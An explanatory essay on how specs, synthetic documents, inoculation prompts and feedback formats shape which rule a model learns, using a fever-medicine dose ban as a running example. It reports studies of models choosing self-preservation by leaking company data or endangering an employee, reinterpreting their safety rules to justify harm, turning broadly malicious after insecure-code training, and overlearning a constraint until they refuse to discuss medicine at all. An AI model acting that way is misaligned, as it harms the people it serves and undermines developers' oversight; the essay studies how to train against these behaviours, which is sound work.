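In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) set out to change a learner's prior. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Developers usually train on demonstrations that follow the spec, but Li and colleagues suspected that demonstrations underspecify the intended behaviour, especially when it depends on complex principles. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec.

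Li and colleagues first tested this on preferences about cheese. The demonstrations were chats in which the assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A general preference for affordable things would explain these choices, but so would a preference for American things, or preferences that apply only to cheese. They wrote one spec for each of the first two explanations and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

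The first copy preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which the chats hadn't covered. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the chats were identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

The chats also contributed, since models that trained on the documents and general instructions but not on the cheese chats showed the intended value less strongly. Bayes' theorem suggests one explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after training on the affordability documents a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to affordability, 0.05 to pro-American values and 0.65 to neither. If the chats are ten times as likely under either value as under neither, these probabilities become 0.72, 0.12 and 0.16. The chats can't separate the two values, but they raise the probability of affordability more because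 the documents had already made it more likely.

### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. Their test resembles the blackmail scenario in *Teaching Claude Why*, but the harmful options include leaking company data and putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explains why fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each conversation in the fine-tuning data had one question and one answer, and none showed the model acting as an agent.

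The comparison method was fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant also writes out its reasoning about the spec, modelled on the imitation stage of a method called deliberative alignment. These are the average rates of harmful conduct:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

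Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. Documents followed by fine-tuning without written reasoning also beat fine-tuning with written reasoning but no documents. The fine-tuning conversations looked nothing like the test, but the documents had discussed its subject, self-preservation, and the relevant principles. A developer therefore shouldn't expect the same improvement on dangers that a spec doesn't mention.

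The advantage also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents added, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach similar results. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times less without written reasoning and 10 times less with it. These figures don't count the documents themselves. When Qwen3-32B trained on the largest sets of conversations with written reasoning, harmful conduct fell close to zero with or without the documents, so the test can't show whether any difference remained. Each result in this comparison comes from a single training run.

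### Rules, subrules and explanations

Li and colleagues used the same method to compare ways of writing a spec. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the reasons behind each rule, and a third broke each rule into many subrules. The last two were equally long, and all three models trained on the same number of tokens.

Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful conduct compared with bare rules. They also reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

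| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

A model given only the rule "give no medicine dose" might not treat "half a spoonful" as a dose. A subrule could forbid spoonfuls, but only if the specifiers thought of them. The explanation that a falling temperature can hide a serious infection applies to a dose in any unit. These results fit *Teaching Claude Why*, where fuller ethical reasoning in the demonstrations was associated with better conduct in new situations, although those demonstrations differed in other ways too. But well-chosen subrules also worked, so the experiment doesn't show that specifiers should replace rules with explanations.

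### An instruction that changes what the examples teach

Developers can also change how well each rule predicts the data without changing any of the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish, all in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. The researchers then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing. The model now answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

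Training examples with Spanish answers could teach a model the rule "always answer in Spanish" or the rule "answer in Spanish when told to". If the prompts don't include an instruction to use Spanish, the second rule predicts English answers, so the examples count heavily against it. If they do, both rules predict Spanish, and the choice between them depends on the model's prior. A model that has already learned to follow instructions about language probably favours the second rule. Tan and colleagues' own explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour. This fits the imitation loss, because training on tokens that are already probable changes the model little.

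The method also works on more harmful traits. Models that learn to write insecure code sometimes develop broadly malicious behaviour, such as promoting anti-human views. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this, although the models still learned to write insecure code. A longer prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

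Another of their experiments shows how much that meaning depends on earlier training. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on the capitalised Spanish answers with one of these prompts. "You are Bob" suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, although the original model would not have connected the phrase with Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

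A separate paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training left less of it afterwards when used in training. Developers can therefore compare candidate instructions before training on any of them, which takes little compute.

This would be a poor way to enforce a ban on doses, though. Suppose a developer has thousands of good answers to parents, many of which include doses, and adds "You state medicine doses" to the prompt during training. The model might stop volunteering doses, but training would have taught it to give them on request. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could bring back the suppressed traits fairly easily. They tested only supervised fine-tuning.

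### Reading the spec is a poor way to predict the result

Developers could predict which rule a learner would adopt if they knew its prior, but they don't have a good way to describe one. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that researchers can't precisely compare the biases of different network designs except by running experiments. General ideas such as a preference for simplicity are too coarse to distinguish between designs.

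Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how much the written description of a value helps. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using both imitation and direct preference optimisation. They then tested each model on scenarios where two values recommend different actions, and calculated how training on one value changed the model's support for each of the others. For example, if a model sided with honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on kindness and 80% afterwards, it closed half of the gap to 100% and scored 0.5.

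The researchers then tried to predict these scores before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Having the base model produce answers for and against each value, then comparing its internal activations, raised the correlation to 0.45. The most any similarity score could reach was 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness.

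A correlation of 0.45 leaves a lot unexplained, so the method is more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them. But the result shows that a developer can learn more about the effects of training by examining the learner than by reading the spec. Liu and colleagues also trained models on 64 sets of six values. The models were better at resisting attempts to change their values when the values in the set had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). Having similar descriptions made no significant difference.

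### Choosing the next piece of data

When a learner's beliefs are explicit, it can calculate which kind of feedback would teach it most. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two behaviours that the person can see. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, so it counts as evidence against many alternatives at once. If the person has reward function $r$ and reliability $k$, the probability of choosing option $c$ from the set $C$ is

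$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{k\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{k\,r(c')}},$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for.

This also gives a formula for written instructions, which Skalse and colleagues' theorems don't cover. An instruction stands for all the behaviours that comply with it, and its value is their average reward. The learner can then draw conclusions from what the writer didn't say. Taken literally, "Do not go into the water" allows a robot to stand still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. Likewise, if the writer could easily have written "no paracetamol" but wrote "no medicine dose", they probably meant to rule out ibuprofen too. The formula requires a list of the instructions the writer might have given instead, which is hard to draw up for a whole rubric.

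Even the type of feedback a person chooses to give is evidence of what they want. Someone who turns a robot off when they could have corrected its path probably thinks stopping it is better than any correction. Jeon and colleagues show in a small simulation that a learner can rule out more reward functions if it takes this choice into account.

To choose the next kind of feedback, the learner picks the one with the highest expected information gain,

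$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,b(r')}\right],$$

where $b$ is its current belief. The average runs over reward functions drawn from $b$ and the choices a person with each one would make. The fraction compares how well a specific reward function predicts the person's choice with how well the learner's mixture of beliefs predicts it.

In the dose example, a demonstration that both rules predict equally well is worth 0 bits. For the learner that starts with a 0.2 belief in the ban, the comparison is worth 0.36 bits. A second comparison is worth 0.46 bits, because the first leaves the learner less certain which rule is correct. The learner's belief is then 0.95, and a third comparison is worth only 0.11 bits.

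The rule undervalues questions that would correct a confidently wrong learner, because it calculates information gain from the learner's own beliefs. This weakness matters for constraints. For the learner that starts at 0.02, the first comparison is worth only 0.05 bits, because the learner is confident that the annotator will prefer the answer with a dose. Someone who knows the intended rule should therefore choose some of the questions.

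### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested when demonstrations and comparisons are most useful by simulating a robot navigating a 25-by-25 grid. The reward was a weighted sum of three features representing a square's colour. At each step, the program chose the demonstration or comparison that it calculated would leave the fewest reward functions still possible, a simpler measure than the information-gain formula. Demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little, but soon stopped adding much. With comparisons, the robot learned the weights more slowly but ended up with more precise estimates. Using both was faster than using comparisons alone and more accurate than using demonstrations alone.

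Palan, Landolfi and colleagues had already used this order for robots in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). They regard comparisons as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. Demonstrations can be inaccurate because people find it hard to control a robot arm with many joints, and because what people do may differ from what they want. Studies of driving, for instance, suggest that people want a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do.

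Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, extended the method and proved that demonstrations followed by well-chosen comparisons provide at least as much information as the same formats in the reverse order. A demonstration that the robot had no part in choosing is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can ask better questions after seeing one.

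In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that a single demonstration helped on all three tasks they tried. One demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. Three demonstrations worked better than one for landing and, early on, for driving. For the robot arm, three worked worse than one but better than none.

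Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the arm demonstrations. Their learner multiplies its belief in each set of weights by an exponential factor for every demonstration. Three flawed demonstrations therefore concentrate the belief more than one does, but around the wrong weights, and later comparisons have to correct it.

### A robot that never reached for its goal

Bıyık and colleagues also ran a study in which 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block while staying low over the table. The participants gave demonstrations with a keyboard, and several complained that this was hard. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the robot that had learned from both formats.

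Robots trained on demonstrations alone in many cases didn't try to reach the goal. Several had put too much weight on avoiding the block. This caused no trouble in the training layout, but in one test layout the block was closer, and the learned reward for reaching the goal no longer outweighed the penalty for going near it. An assistant could likewise learn a constraint at the expense of the task's purpose if it learned the ban on doses so strongly that it refused to discuss medicine at all.

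The robot also needs to ask questions that people can answer. An older method picks the comparison whose result the learner finds hardest to predict. It gives the highest score to a choice between two identical options, which teaches the learner nothing because the person can only answer at random. Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the learner's, so such a question scores zero. In Bıyık and colleagues' studies, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer, and simulated learners needed fewer of them.

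### When people are less reliable than the learner thinks

Whether it is better to start with demonstrations or comparisons can depend on how reliably people act on their intentions. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) varied this reliability in simulated people. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable but less informative when they made many mistakes, even when the reliability setting was the same for both formats.

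They also found that overestimating people's reliability is much worse than underestimating it. In the dose example, suppose the learner's belief in the ban is 0.69 and an annotator mistakenly prefers the answer with a dose. If the learner assumes that annotators are right 90% of the time, its belief falls to 0.20. If it assumes 99%, its belief falls to 0.02, and it would need two correct verdicts at 90% reliability to consider the ban the more likely rule again.

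Ghosal and colleagues suggest first measuring how reliable people's feedback is by testing them on a task with a known right answer. For the fever assistant, annotators could judge some pairs of answers in which one clearly breaks a stated rule. Their error rate on those pairs would show how much a single verdict about doses should count.

### From robots to language models

The learners in these experiments are far simpler than a language model. The robots had a short list of features and only needed to find the weights, whereas nobody can list all the features of a good answer. The robots also had explicit beliefs, so they could calculate the value of a question. A developer can only approximate that calculation for a language model, for instance by training several copies and looking for prompts on which their outputs conflict.

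The quality of demonstrations may differ too. Most people struggle to steer a robot arm from a keyboard, but many can write a good reply to a worried parent, so a thousand well-written replies might be worth having even though three clumsy arm movements were not. For tasks that few people can do well, such as writing a long legal argument, the robot results may be the better guide.

The order, with demonstrations before comparisons, carries over more easily. InstructGPT also used it, and it makes practical sense because comparisons reveal little about good answers if the model can't yet write any. But Bıyık and colleagues' proof requires each comparison to be chosen based on what the learner already knows. A large batch of comparisons collected in advance isn't tailored in this way, except that developers often take the answers from a model that has already learned from the demonstrations.

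An ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same beliefs from the same data, whatever order the data came in. A neural network may not, because each stage of training changes how it responds to the next. Li and colleagues put the documents before the demonstrations for this reason. Their results show that the combination works, but not how much of the benefit depends on the order.

### Finding the cases where the rules disagree

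The dose example suggests a procedure that doesn't require explicit beliefs. The first step is to list the rules a learner might adopt instead of the intended one. Suppose the specifiers want the assistant never to state a dose of any medicine for a child of any age, and no parent asks for one in their thousand demonstrations. At least three other rules fit those demonstrations: withhold doses unless the parent asks, withhold them only for babies under three months, or withhold them only for paracetamol.

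Next, the specifiers look for prompts on which the rules disagree:

| Prompt | Intended rule | Unless asked | Under three months only | Paracetamol only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-week-old, no question about medicine | No dose | No dose | No dose | No dose |
| Ten-week-old, parent asks for a paracetamol dose | No dose | Dose | No dose | No dose |
| Three-year-old, parent asks for a paracetamol dose | No dose | Dose | Dose | No dose |
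| Three-year-old, parent asks for an ibuprofen dose | No dose | Dose | Dose | Dose |

More examples of the first kind would add nothing, whereas the last prompt separates the intended rule from all three rivals. Writing the table may also reveal that the specifiers haven't agreed on what to tell the parent of the three-year-old, a question the data can't resolve for them.

Before adding anything, they should run the current model many times on each prompt, which is the most direct way to see its prior. If it already declines to give a dose in every case, the existing data may be enough for this learner. If it gives one for the three-year-old, they know to add data that covers that case.

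The new data can come in any format that distinguishes between the rules. A different format from the original may help, because two sources with different gaps leave less ambiguity together than either does alone. If the learner has never seen a case like the last prompt, a demonstration of a good reply to it may be enough. If the model keeps giving doses, the specifiers can pair one of its answers with a copy that leaves out the dose and mark the copy as better. If doses appear in unexpected forms, such as "half a spoonful", a judge can use a rubric line to check whatever the policy writes. When there are too many cases to list, Li and colleagues' results suggest training on documents that explain the reason.

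The specifiers should then test the retrained model on prompts they kept out of the data, such as a question about cough syrup for a six-year-old. The added data can also introduce new rival rules. If every added example has a parent mentioning a medicine and the assistant declining, the learner might adopt "decline whenever a parent mentions medicine". A test prompt in which a parent writes "I gave my baby paracetamol an hour ago and the fever has gone down" would expose this, because the assistant still needs to send that baby to a doctor.

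No list of rival rules will be complete, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people who only read the spec will miss some. Training several copies of the model with different random seeds can reveal others. If the copies respond differently to a prompt, the data don't determine the response. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because all the copies start from the same base model and could share a mistake.

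Bıyık and colleagues' robot stops asking when even the best remaining question isn't worth the burden of asking it. Specifiers can decide when to stop in a similar way, but they should consider how much harm a rival rule could do as well as how likely the learner is to adopt it. A 2% chance that the assistant will tell the parent of a ten-week-old what dose to give probably justifies another round of annotation, but the same chance that it has learned the wrong tone may not.
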